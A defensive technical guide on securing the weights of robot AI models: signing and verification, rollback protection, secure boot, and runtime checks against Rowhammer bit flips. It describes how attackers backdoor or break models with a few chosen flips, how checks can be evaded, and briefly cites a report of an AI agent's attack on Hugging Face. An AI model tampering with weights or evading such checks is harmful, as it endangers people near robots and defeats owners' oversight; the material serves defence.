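An owner can learn most of what they need for a decision by checking four things about the computer that runs the model, without hammering any memory.

- **Untrusted code.** Every attack in the table starts with a program that the attacker runs on the machine. If only approved software runs there, Rowhammer has no starting point. The owner should count customers' apps, contractors' test programs and any network service with a flaw like the one in LeRobot's policy server. That flaw may let an attacker change the weights directly, in which case Rowhammer adds little.
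- **Type of memory.** An RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 is vulnerable unless the owner has good evidence to the contrary. For any other GDDR6 card, and for Jetson, the honest entry in the threat model is "unknown". If untrusted code has to run on such a machine, the owner should ask the manufacturer for test results on that exact model.
- **ECC setting.** On GDDR6 cards, ECC is often off by default. Switching it on takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the model by up to 10%, so the owner should measure whether the robot still meets its deadlines. It also repairs chance faults, which makes it worth having even where no untrusted code runs. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but the counter on Lin and colleagues' card became unreliable after a few thousand errors.
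- **Remote and shared inference.** On a rented graphics card that several customers use in turn, the other customers' programs are untrusted code. Lin and colleagues advise against this kind of sharing, according to The Hacker News. The owner should ask the provider whether the card is shared, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and whether one customer's memory error stops everyone's programs. NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards can confine an error to the program that caused it.

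Suppose the warehouse moves its model from the twenty arms to one rented A5000 with ECC on, and another customer uses the same card. By Lin and colleagues' estimate, a hostile customer could stop the card every 20 minutes, and a cloud provider can take up to 20 minutes to bring it back. All twenty arms could be without a model for up to about half the time, even though nobody had altered the weights. Renting the whole card would cost more but keep other customers' programs off it.

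Owners have to repeat the check when attacks improve. The Next Web reports that the Toronto team will publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, after which using it will take much less skill. An owner who accepted the risk on one of the four cards because the attack seemed too difficult should reconsider before then.

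## Signing, storing and loading the weights

Rowhammer matters only on some computers, but every robot that runs a learned model gets its weights from files. Cryptography can protect these files well if the responsible party signs one particular set and each robot loads only that set. This is difficult because the files change form on their way to the robot, and the program that checks them is also a file that someone could replace.

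### Approving and signing the files

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore as good as comparing the whole files, provided the reference hash is correct. If the reference hash is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder who replaces one can replace both.

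A digital signature removes this weakness by using a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A robot needs only the public key, which an attacker can't use to sign altered weights.

People can easily mistake a hash check for a signature check. NVIDIA's packaged model servers automatically compare each download with a checksum, a short fingerprint like a hash. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure that users must run to check the publisher's signature. Just before the check, they download the certificate containing NVIDIA's public key from NVIDIA's server. An intruder who controlled both that server and the downloads could supply a false model, signature and certificate that all match. It is safer to download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and reuse that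 copy.

The owner also has to sign the files that come with the weights. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for running NVIDIA's robot model, has the user download ten files. Only two contain weights, and the others include settings and normalization statistics.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing tool lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the whole manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry also includes the file's path, so if two files' names are swapped, they no longer match the manifest. The tool puts the manifest and signature in a separate file, which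 leaves the model files unchanged.

To check a model, the tool verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes every file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, because a loading program might load them. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite language models, requires that nobody has added, removed or modified any file in the folder.

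The tools are usable but young. The latest release on CERN's copy of a package index, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is from October 2025 and is labelled "alpha". In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026), a July 2026 podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said that version 1.2 would come soon. He also said that the first stable release had caused compatibility problems for early users who had adopted a test format. Owners should therefore pin the tool's version and check that a new version can still verify old signatures before upgrading.

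Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, another model hub, generates a signature when a user uploads a model. IBM also signs Granite, but calls the signing feature experimental. The GR00T tutorial has users download NVIDIA's model from Hugging Face instead of NGC, and it includes no signature check. It pins the source code to one revision but doesn't specify a revision for the weights.

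### Looking after the signing key

Once robots accept only signed files, the private key becomes the most valuable secret in the system, because anyone who can use it can sign a file that every robot will accept. It should never be on a robot. Version 1.1 of the signing tool added support for USB security keys, which sign files without revealing the private key. A company that releases a model once a month could keep its security key in a safe and require two people to be present whenever it is used. This is little trouble for robot weights, though it would be tedious for software that changes every hour.

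Sigstore, the method OpenSSF recommends, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The person signing logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's email system, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a newly made key to that identity. The tool then signs the model, records the event in a public log and discards the key so that nobody can steal it later.

Someone who takes over the email account can still sign. The log is meant to expose such misuse, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a rogue insider's signature as an example. This works only if someone at the company monitors the log for unauthorized signatures.

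The person checking also has to specify whose signature is acceptable. IBM's instructions require both a particular email address and IBM's identity provider. A check that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would provide almost no protection, because an attacker can open an account and sign an altered model under their own name.

Robots without an internet connection can use Sigstore too. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, its software libraries can verify content offline. The owner has to install the verification keys in advance and update them from time to time.

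### Whose signature a robot should require

A hub's signature shows only that a file has not changed since the hub signed it. Maruseac says that the Hugging Face accounts offering Llama models include one that belongs to Meta, the developer, and others that belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that users can't rely on a familiar name. If the hub signed every upload, the malicious versions would have valid signatures too.

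NVIDIA's catalogue has a milder form of this problem. Its announcement shows, as one example, Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature confirms that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match what Meta released, so the user relies on NVIDIA to have copied or converted the model correctly. That may be reasonable, but the user should know that the signature is NVIDIA's.

In a case study by OpenSSF, a hub verifies each signature and displays the result as a badge, while access controls limit who can sign for an organisation. Users can also verify the signature themselves, and the owner of a robot should do so on their own computer, because someone who had taken over the hub could display the badge next to any file. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Its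 later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reported no effect on customer-facing models.

For the warehouse with twenty arms, two signatures make sense. The contractor signs the fine-tuned model, and the warehouse checks that signature on arrival. After testing the model, the warehouse signs it with its own key, and the arms accept only the warehouse's signature. Someone who steals the contractor's key can send the warehouse a false model, but the arms will reject it unless the warehouse signs it.

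Neither signature helps if the contractor's model already contained a backdoor. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing tool, assumes that nobody has compromised the training computers, and recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, before deployment and before further training. The last check, which is easy to forget, would have caught a case Maruseac mentions, in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by altering a saved checkpoint from which the training then resumed. A signature on the finished model would only have certified the sabotaged result.

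### Converting the model and signing again

The GR00T tutorial turns a checkpoint of about 6.5 GB into eight compiled engines for Jetson Thor. It also produces a file of precomputed constants and a small file that the program reads to determine how to run the engines. None of these files appears in any manifest the publisher could have signed, so the publisher's signature can't cover them. The program also still uses part of the original model, including the table that turns the words of an instruction into numbers. The tutorial loads GR00T's vision-language part from a second repository, which a signature on the first wouldn't cover.

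For a fleet, it is better to convert the model to an engine once, on a locked-down computer with the same type of GPU as the robots. The owner tests the result, signs everything the robot will load, and sends out the signed set. Engines don't transfer between GPU types, so each type needs its own engines and signature. Each robot could instead convert the model itself, which takes 10 to 15 minutes on a Thor, but it would then have to approve its own result, and an intruder with administrator rights could make it approve something else.

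An attacker could also tamper with the model during conversion. In the tutorial, the user downloads a script and runs it immediately, without checking its contents. The script changes 13 source files, including those that export the model and build the engines. Nothing suggests that the script is malicious, but anyone who replaced it could alter the engines, and the original checkpoint would still pass its signature check.

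Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes won't necessarily show whether the converted file was tampered with. NVIDIA's compiler tries several ways of doing each calculation on the actual chip and keeps the fastest, so two legitimate runs may choose differently and produce different bytes. The signer therefore needs a record of the checkpoint's hash, the revision of the source code and the patch, the versions of the conversion tools, and the calibration data. Calibration sets the ranges for rounding the weights and intermediate values, and the tutorial does it with just ten samples of robot data.

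OMS doesn't yet have a convenient place for this record, because one signature file can hold only one type of statement. Version 2 is supposed to gather many statements in one file, including statements that model B is a quantized version of model A. Maruseac points out that the proposed layout puts each statement on its own line, so someone could delete one. A robot should therefore require particular statements, such as the warehouse's approval, instead of accepting whatever the file contains.

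The owner can sign a conversion record without waiting for version 2. The current tool treats a model as a folder of files, so the owner can write the record as a text file, put it in the folder and sign everything together. If a base model later turns out to have a backdoor, the owner can use these records to find which engines came from it. OpenSSF is developing a tool called GUAC that could search such records automatically.

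Tests also need repeating after conversion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change, and moving most of a model to four bits is surely a material change. In the GR00T tutorial, conversion raised the average error against recorded movements from 0.0131 to 0.0158, though Jetson AI Lab reports no measurable loss in task success. An owner with a different task should run the acceptance tests on the converted engines, because the robot will run those rather than the original model.

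### Avoiding files that can run code

Some file formats let an attacker run code as well as change the weights. Loading a model file in the pickle format can run code chosen by whoever made the file, with all the permissions of the program that loads it. The LeRobot flaw carried the same risk because the software unpacked network data with pickle.

A signature helps only if the robot checks it before loading the file. By the time a program has loaded a malicious pickle file and hashed the weights inside, the attacker's code has already run and may have altered the check.

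The safetensors format avoids this problem. A safetensors file begins with a plain list of the name, number type, shape and position of each array it contains. The rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program has nothing to execute, so at worst it reads bad numbers. GR00T's original weights come in this format.

But the format may change during conversion. The tutorial saves its precomputed constants in a ".pt" file, PyTorch's usual extension for files that use pickle. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of pickle instructions, which removes most of the danger unless a programmer turns the restriction off. Compiled engines normally contain GPU code, so owners should load only engines that they built or whose builder they trust. Some model folders also include Python files that the loading program runs if the user allows it.

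The weights in a safetensors file can hold a backdoor as easily as those in a pickle file, so the file still needs a signature.

### Keeping old versions from coming back

A plain signature doesn't expire. Suppose the warehouse discovers that version 12 of its model sometimes swings the arm too close to people, and replaces it with version 13. An intruder who gets into the storage account can't forge a signature, but can put version 12 back, and its signature will still be valid.

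The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, prevents attackers from passing off old signed files as current by having the robot check version numbers and expiry dates as well as signatures. The operator publishes signed lists of approved files and their hashes, and a signed snapshot that gives the current version of each list. A small signed timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. This file expires quickly, so the operator renews it, perhaps every day.

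Before an update, the robot fetches the timestamp, then the snapshot, then the list, and compares their version numbers with the highest it has received. If an arm has already received list 13, it refuses list 12. If the intruder blocks all information about list 13, the arm's last timestamp expires, and its software can report that its information is out of date. A separate file specifies the keys for each job and how many of them must sign, which lets the operator replace a stolen key without visiting every robot. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own verification keys.

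Uptane adapts TUF to cars, and its main addition, a second server called the director, suits robot fleets well. The first server holds the approved files, with signatures from keys that the operator keeps offline. The director signs instructions about which vehicle should install which file. A vehicle installs only approved files that the director has assigned to it, so an intruder who takes over the director can choose only among approved files.

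An authentic model can still do harm if it runs on the wrong robot, for example if it was trained for a different gripper. The list of approved models should therefore state which robot type each model is for, and the robot should check that this matches its own hardware.

Three practical problems remain. If a robot keeps its highest version number on an ordinary disk, restoring an old copy of the disk also restores an older number, so the number belongs in protected storage that can only count upwards. Expiry dates need a clock that an attacker can't turn back. And sometimes the operator wants the old weights back because version 13 turned out worse than version 12. The operator should then sign the old weights again as version 14, so that the robots can keep rejecting lower version numbers.

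Update packages need to be signed even if they are encrypted. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-1442, in which attackers could obtain the keys protecting a robot's update packages and use them to build packages that passed the integrity check. If the same key encrypts and decrypts packages, every robot needs access to it, so an attacker who extracts it from one robot may be able to forge updates for the whole fleet. Robots need only the public key to check a signature. VicOne, which sells robot security products, recommends checking the weights against known hashes before each update instead of relying only on the signature around the whole package. That is sensible if the list of hashes is signed with a different key.

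### Starting a Jetson from code that nobody has replaced

The program that checks the weights runs on the robot, and an intruder could replace it with one that always reports success. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by verifying each piece of start-up software before it runs.

On NVIDIA's Jetson computers, the boot process starts with the boot ROM, permanent code inside the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the boot ROM uses keys from fuses in the same chip to check the bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the system. An older edition states that a fuse bit set to 1 can't be changed back to 0. This stops an attacker from undoing the protection, but it also stops an owner from correcting a wrong key.

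A Jetson doesn't enforce this protection until someone writes the fuses, which the robot's manufacturer normally does. The older edition also has the owner download a separate package first. A buyer should ask whether the manufacturer has written the fuses and who holds the private key. NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux 36.4.4* added support for signing start-up software with a hardware security module, a device that keeps private keys inside and signs on request.

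The protection from the fuses ends at the bootloader. The bootloader then has to check the Linux kernel with its own keys, and the kernel has to make sure that nobody has changed the program that checks the weights. An owner who hears that a robot "has secure boot" should ask how far this chain of checks goes. If it stops at the bootloader, an attacker can replace the program that checks the weights. The chain also depends on each piece being free of flaws, as ONEKEY showed by breaking into Jetson's start-up code.

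Verified read-only storage can extend the chain to the weights. Linux has a feature for this called dm-verity. When the owner prepares the storage, a tool divides it into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. For 7 GB of weights, the numbers of blocks are

1,708,985 data blocks → 13,352 → 105 → 1 hash blocks

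The hash blocks take up about 55 MB, less than 1% of the space. The owner signs the root hash, and the kernel checks each block against the hash tree when reading it. If someone has changed a block, the read fails. This makes it hard for an intruder to leave lasting changes, since altered files won't load after a restart. To update the model, the robot writes a complete new image to a second partition and switches over once the image passes its checks. The robot's builder has to set this up for the partition that holds the weights.

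### Why an encrypted disk isn't enough

Disk encryption protects against someone who removes the robot's storage or copies its contents. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* gives instructions for enabling it on Jetson Orin modules, so it may not be on by default. Once it is enabled, a protected part of the processor called the secure world derives a passphrase unique to each device and passes it to the start-up software, which unlocks the disk.

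Disk encryption protects the weights only if an attacker can't get that passphrase. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Disk Encryption for AGX Orin with prompt asking for passphrase*, a user describes encrypting an Orin's disk without secure boot and with the example key from NVIDIA's instructions, which anyone can look up. Without secure boot, an attacker may also be able to start the computer with different software and request the passphrase from the secure world. Canonical's *Full disk encryption with OP-TEE* describes how, as a precaution, the system on other devices with ARM processors unlocks the disk and then blocks all further requests for the key until the next restart.

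Even a well-kept key doesn't give integrity. Jetson uses an encryption method called AES-XTS, according to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts*. It encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes and adds nothing that would reveal a change. If someone without the key alters one encrypted bit, the computer decrypts the whole block to 16 random bytes and carries on. In a BF16 model, those bytes become eight random weights. A quarter of all BF16 bit patterns stand for numbers above 10^19 in size or for error values, so the chance that at least one of the eight is that extreme is

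1 − (3/4)^8 ≈ 0.90

An attacker who alters an encrypted disk can't choose the new weights but may ruin the model. They could also copy the encrypted disk and write the same bytes back later, and the old weights would still decrypt correctly. Encryption does nothing against an intruder who has logged in to the running robot, because the system decrypts and encrypts files for them as it would for any other user. An owner who wants both secrecy and integrity needs encryption plus either verified storage or a signature check.

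### When the weights are on another computer

A robot that gets its actions from a server can't hash the server's files. TLS, the usual encrypted connection, lets the robot confirm that it has reached the right server and that nobody has altered the messages on the way, but not which model produced them. NVIDIA's start command for a GR00T server specifies the model on Hugging Face but no version, so a new server might load weights that the robot's owner has never tested.

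The owner of both machines can simply treat the server like a robot, with signed files, secure boot and a check at loading. If another company runs the server, the robot needs attestation, cryptographic evidence of what the server has loaded. It could work like this:

1. The robot sends the server a new random number.
2. Trusted hardware in the server signs a statement containing that number, the hashes of the software it started and of the model files, and the key for the current connection.
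3. The robot checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the hashes with those its owner has approved.
4. Only then does it accept actions over that connection.

The random number prevents the server from replaying an old statement. Including the connection's key stops an intruder from passing on an honest server's statement while sending actions from a different machine. The software's hash matters because that software computes the model's hash, and altered software could report any value. A fleet operator can use the same method to check remotely what each robot has loaded, if the robot's computer supports it.

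This requires suitable hardware and a provider willing to set it up. Sharif states, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. The draft proposes such a system, so its account isn't neutral, but a robot's owner still can't assume that a provider offers this.

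A simpler check catches honest mistakes. At the start of each session, the robot can send the server a few recorded images, with the model's random noise fixed, and compare the returned actions with stored ones. A different model version would probably give visibly different actions. The check would not detect a backdoor, and a dishonest server could recognise the test images and use the approved model only for those.

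### Checking at the moment of loading

Maruseac says that some users check a model's signature once after downloading it, then put the model in storage that nobody can change and trust that storage from then on, while others check the signature before each load. He hopes that PyTorch and similar software will eventually refuse to load a model with a bad signature, but for now a robot's builder has to add that check.

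It costs little time. At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing 7 GB of weights takes

7 GB / 2 GB/s = 3.5 seconds

The real rate depends on the robot's disk and processor, so the owner should measure it. At 0.5 GB per second, the same check would take 14 seconds, which is still tolerable when a robot starts up.

The program should hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashes the file, closes it and then reopens it to load the weights, an intruder has a few seconds to swap the file. The program can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing that copy and loading the weights from it. Verified storage also protects against this, because the kernel checks each block whenever it reads it from the disk.

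The builder also has to decide what happens when the check fails. The robot isn't yet moving at start-up, so the software can usually refuse to load the weights safely and report which file didn't match. Keeping a second approved copy on the robot lets it recover from a damaged disk without a technician. That copy has to pass the same signature and version checks, or an attacker could corrupt the main copy to make the robot fall back on an old one.

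The table shows which adversary each step stops and what can still get past it.

| Step | Who or what it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the publisher's signature | Intruder at the hub, impostor with a similar account name | A publisher or fine-tuner who signs a model with a backdoor |
| Signing the converted files with the deployer's key | Thief with the storage password, anyone who alters files after approval | Tampering during conversion, before the deployer signs |
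| Using file formats without code | Supplier or hub intruder who wants to run a program on the robot | Altered weights in a harmless format |
| Checking versions and expiry dates | Intruder in the update channel who puts back an old approved model | Thief with enough of the signing keys |
| Secure boot with verified storage | Person with the robot in hand, network intruder who wants changes to survive a restart | Network intruder who changes the weights in memory |
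| Disk encryption | Person who wants to read the weights or passwords from the storage | Person who damages or restores encrypted data, intruder who has logged in |
| Attestation of a remote server | Provider or intruder who loads a different model | Changes after the server has measured the model |
| Hashing at load | Chance faults on disk, any change to the file since approval | Untrusted program or chance fault that flips bits in memory |

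## Protecting the weights in memory while the robot runs

A robot may run for days after checking its weights at start-up. In that time, a program can overwrite the loaded weights, or Rowhammer or a random fault can flip bits in them. The table compares the main defences for a model with 7 billion INT8 weights, assuming that a program can read and hash 2 GB per second, as in the load-time example.

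| Defence | What it catches or prevents | How soon | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping untrusted programs off the computer | Rowhammer, direct writes by such programs | Before any change | Less freedom to install software | Chance faults, break-ins through approved programs |
| ECC | Isolated bit flips | When the processor reads the weight | 0.4 to 0.9 GB of memory, some speed | Some groups of flips, anything a program writes normally |
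| Repeated hashing of all weights | Any lasting change | Within 3.5 seconds | Most of a processor core, 2 GB/s of memory traffic | Whatever the robot does before the check finds the change |
| Checking only selected weights | Changes in those weights | Within 0.19 seconds for 5.3% of the weights | The same load, or less if it runs less often | Changes anywhere else |
| Running the model on a known input | Most flips that alter its output | After one extra run | About 49 ms of GPU time on a Jetson Thor | Very small changes, possibly backdoors |
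| Reloading from a verified copy | Nothing, but it removes changes | At each reload | Several seconds without a model | The cause of the change |

### Preventing changes and correcting them

Allowing only approved software to run on the robot's computer keeps out both Rowhammer attacks and programs that could overwrite the weights directly, without slowing the computer down. On a Jetson, where the processor and GPU share one memory, a program with administrator rights can reach the weights. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier and used another program to recover every byte of their weights, without exploiting any flaw. Naskar tested only reading, but a program with that access can usually write as well. The owner should therefore give administrator rights only to programs they would trust with the weights.

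Approved software can still have flaws, and chance faults need no software at all. ECC acts whenever the processor reads a weight, so a flip that it corrects never affects the robot. Gao and colleagues estimate the memory cost for a 7-billion-weight model by assuming one byte of parity, meaning extra check bits, for every eight bytes of weights:

7 GB / 8 ≈ 0.9 GB

The time for checking comes on top. The NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 use one byte for every 16, which halves the figure.

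Encrypting the weights in memory does not by itself stop an attacker from changing them. Naskar's *Tessera* is a design for a chip that would keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them on the way to the AI processor. It combines each bit of a weight with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who knows which bits matter can therefore target them as effectively as if the weights were unencrypted. Naskar calls this the highest-priority gap in the design and sketches a remedy, a keyed fingerprint for every 64 bytes of weights. If each fingerprint were 16 bytes, the fingerprints for a 7 GB model would take up another 1.75 GB.

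### How long an altered model can act

A program that hashes all the weights again and again will eventually find any lasting change, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. One pass over 7 GB takes 3.5 seconds at the assumed rate. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, an altered model may act about 35 times in one pass:

3.5 s × 10 decisions per second = 35 decisions

The program achieves this only if it divides the weights into blocks and checks each block's hash as soon as it has read the block. With a single hash for the whole model, it can detect a change only at the end of a pass. If a weight near the beginning changes just after the program reads it, the change goes unnoticed until the end of the next pass, up to 7 seconds or 70 decisions later. Separate hashes for 4,096-byte blocks take up about 55 MB, as in verified storage, so there is little reason to accept the longer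 delay.

Continuous hashing keeps a processor core busy. One pass a minute would use about 6% of the core's time, but an altered model could then make about 600 decisions before the program found the change. Hashing also adds memory traffic. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes how programs on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano compete for the shared memory connection, while the GPU has a reserved share. A hashing program might therefore delay the robot's motor control more than its model, and the owner should measure the timing of both while the program runs.

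The GPU could hash the weights faster than the CPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes this for servers, where hashing a 100 GB model on the CPU can take several minutes. Its target is less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which requires reading memory at more than 1,000 GB a second. NVIDIA rates the Jetson Thor's memory at 273 GB a second, so reading a 7 GB model would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the robot's model would have to share memory bandwidth with the check.

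Whether a few seconds is good enough depends partly on how fast an attacker can cause bit flips. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer intervals between checks are acceptable because flips take so long to cause, about 30 hours per memory bank in the first experiments on graphics cards. GPUThor has since caused a flip every 2.4 seconds on average, at its best rate on an RTX A6000. Even at that rate, a continuous check of every weight would typically find the first flip or two before many more followed. That is useful for π₀.₅, which took 300 chosen flips to stop, but much less so for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed after one. Continuous checking also doesn't help much against someone with write access, who can change thousands of weights at once.

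A simple checksum, such as a sum of the weights in each group, takes less computation than a cryptographic hash but misses some changes. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, missed 0.66% of single flips and 0.22% of sets of ten flips with its shortest checksum. Those rates are acceptable for random faults. But an attacker who knows the formula could choose changes that leave the checksum the same, so a checksum meant to stop attackers needs a secret key.

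### Reading the copy that the robot uses

Hashing the weights file again does not check the copy in working memory. On a computer with a separate graphics card (GPU), the model runs from the card's own memory, and the weights in main memory may be only a leftover copy. Spoczynski and Melara point out that someone with access to the GPU's memory could alter the model after the CPU has checked it. The check therefore has to read the memory the model runs from, for example by hashing the weights on the GPU.

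The reference hashes have to reflect how the weights are laid out in memory. A compiled engine may arrange its weights differently there than in its file, in which case hashes of the file won't match even if the weights are intact. The program can instead hash the loaded weights immediately after the load-time check and use those hashes as its reference. If a weight changes after the check but before it is hashed, the reference will include the error. A warehouse with twenty identical arms can reduce this risk by comparing the reference hashes from all of them, provided they load the engine in the same layout.

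The reference should also cover the quantization scales, normalization statistics and other small sets of numbers that affect the robot's movement. Checking them takes almost no extra time.

### Keeping an intruder away from the checker

An intruder with administrator rights can stop an ordinary checking program or replace its reference hashes, so the checker needs protection from the system it checks.

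Processors with ARM's TrustZone, including those in Jetson computers, have a "secure world" that the normal system can't read or change. *TEE-X* (2026), which describes a system for running vision models privately on a Jetson AGX Xavier, shows that the secure world has only a small memory area of its own. Programs in the secure world can also read ordinary memory that the normal system shares with them, and this doesn't count against the limit. A program that checks the weights from there could therefore leave them in ordinary memory and keep only its own code and reference hashes in the protected area. Gao and colleagues count 437 weight matrices in the discrete OpenVLA, so one 32-byte hash for each would take up about 14 KB.

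In this arrangement, the secure program gets the location of the shared memory from the normal system, so an intruder could direct the checker to an untouched copy of the weights while the robot runs an altered one. To prevent this, the secure program would have to confirm for itself which memory the GPU is using. *TEE-X* keeps the GPU out of the secure world because using it could expose the weights, so a checker designed the same way would run at CPU speed.

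Other ways to protect the checker are further from use in robots. Spoczynski and Melara's framework can compute hashes on today's GPUs, but its protection against tampering with the check depends on a future Intel technology for servers. *Michscan* (2025) checks a model from outside by measuring the chip's power consumption, which removes the need to trust the computer, but it is meant for very small models. Even an unprotected checker can detect chance faults, and bit flips caused by a hostile program that hasn't yet gained administrator rights.

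### Protecting only the most sensitive weights

Selective protection covers only the small share of weights whose alteration does the most damage. Checking 5.3% of the weights takes about 0.19 seconds, or the time the robot takes to make two decisions, instead of 3.5 seconds for all of them. How well this works depends on whether an attacker can do as much damage by altering the other 94.7%.

Gao and colleagues tested this by preventing the attacker from altering certain weights, then rerunning the whole search for damaging flips. This is a much fairer test than repeating the original flips, which would fail as soon as the defence covered them. The first results are success rates in simulated tasks, each based on 30 attempts. The unaltered robot succeeded 90% of the time.

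| Protected weights | Share of the model | After 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| One early layer of the language model | 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| A random selection | 3.0% | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |

With the early layer protected, the robot succeeded 24 times in 30 after three flips, compared with 3 times in 30 when a random selection of about as many weights was protected. The choice of layer therefore matters far more than the number of protected weights. With that layer unavailable, the search selected flips in three later layers, and 100 of these still reduced the robot's usual successes by a third. The 95% interval for the success rate after those 100 flips runs from 40.6% to 77.3%, so the true loss could be small or more than half.

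The second set of results is open-loop. Gao and colleagues counted the model as broken when its action moved by more than 0.5.

| Protected weights | Share of the model | Flips needed to break it | Change in action after 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 | 0.83 |
| Action head | 2.3% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Action head and early layer | 5.3% | 100 | 0.14 |
| First six layers of the language model | 20.6% | 100 | 0.12 |

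Protecting only the action head, which produces the movement, failed because the attack targeted the early layer instead and needed no more flips than before. Protecting both raised the number of flips needed from 3 to 100. Protecting four times as many weights brought no further gain.

The two tables probably describe different models, because the change of 0.83 matches Gao and colleagues' figure for OpenVLA-OFT, while the success rates match those for the discrete OpenVLA. An owner therefore shouldn't assume that protecting 3.1% of OpenVLA-OFT would keep it working, or that 5.3% is the right amount for the discrete version.

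The method failed on π₀, where Gao and colleagues protected 14% of the action expert but the attack found enough damaging flips in the rest. They conclude that flow-matching models need broader protection, though stopping those models took many more flips even without it.

All of these results assume perfect protection. Gao and colleagues didn't build a check, so they didn't measure how long one would take, how it would fit into the robot's control cycle, or whether an attacker could switch it off. Checking the early layer would take about 0.11 seconds at the assumed rate, long enough for the robot to make at least one decision with altered weights.

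Experiments on image models also suggest that the share of weights that needs protecting varies. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), protecting about 1% of the weights reduced an attack's damage to the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 88.9% to zero, but the damage to MobileNet-V2, a smaller model, was still 44.3%. The paper suggests keeping several copies of every weight's sign bit and taking a majority vote. Two extra copies for 7 billion weights would take 1.75 GB. In Gao and colleagues' trial on a real arm, 96 of the 100 chosen flips hit sign bits, so the vote would have undone nearly all of them. But an attacker who expected the vote could flip the next bit instead, which changes a weight by up to half as much as flipping the sign bit.

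Selective protection is also a poor choice against random bit flips in BF16 models. If 68 random flips hit a model with 5.3% of its weights protected, about 64 land in the unprotected weights. The chance that at least one of these hits a top exponent bit is still about 98%.

### A backdoor outside the protected weights

Gao and colleagues' attacker could alter only the layers of the language model and the action head or action expert, which generate actions. Their search therefore could not identify sensitive weights in the parts that process images.

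FlipVLA, the backdoor attack by Zhao and colleagues, targeted one of those parts. In OpenVLA-OFT, all 68 flips were in the projector, which converts image patches for the language model. In GR00T N1.7, they were in the module that connects the vision-language model to the part that produces actions. Checking only Gao and colleagues' 5.3% would have missed the OpenVLA-OFT attack. Neither team tested this, but it follows from where the flips were. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a similar case in language models that have a memory table. Verifying the table does not reveal the backdoor, because the attack alters only the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model.

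An owner who protects only the parts of the model that published attacks have used will always be reacting to past attacks, and the next one may use a different part. Adding the projector to the list of protected parts would be easy, because the two layers that FlipVLA altered contain about 52 million weights, less than 1% of the model. However, this would still leave other parts exposed.

A better use of such a list is to decide which weights to check most often. Suppose the checker spends half its time on the projector, the early layer and the action head, which make up about 6% of the model, and the other half on everything else. It would find a change in the first group within about 0.4 seconds, or four decisions, and a change anywhere else within 6.6 seconds. Changes in most of the model would take longer to find than if the checker treated all weights equally, but it would still check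 every weight.

Gao and colleagues also consider moving the weights around in memory so that an attacker can't find the sensitive ones. They point out that an attacker may work out a fixed arrangement, but repeatedly moving several gigabytes generates a lot of memory traffic. Shuffling also doesn't detect tampering, so it can only supplement an integrity check.

### Checking the model's output instead

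A checker can also look for the effects of altered weights. When the owner deploys a language model, Tahmasivand and colleagues' LM-Fix runs it on a fixed input and stores the last layer's output. Later, LM-Fix runs the same input again and compares the two outputs. Any difference means that something has changed. Because the test uses the model's normal route through the hardware, it always tests the copy in use and can also reveal faults in the processor's cache or arithmetic.

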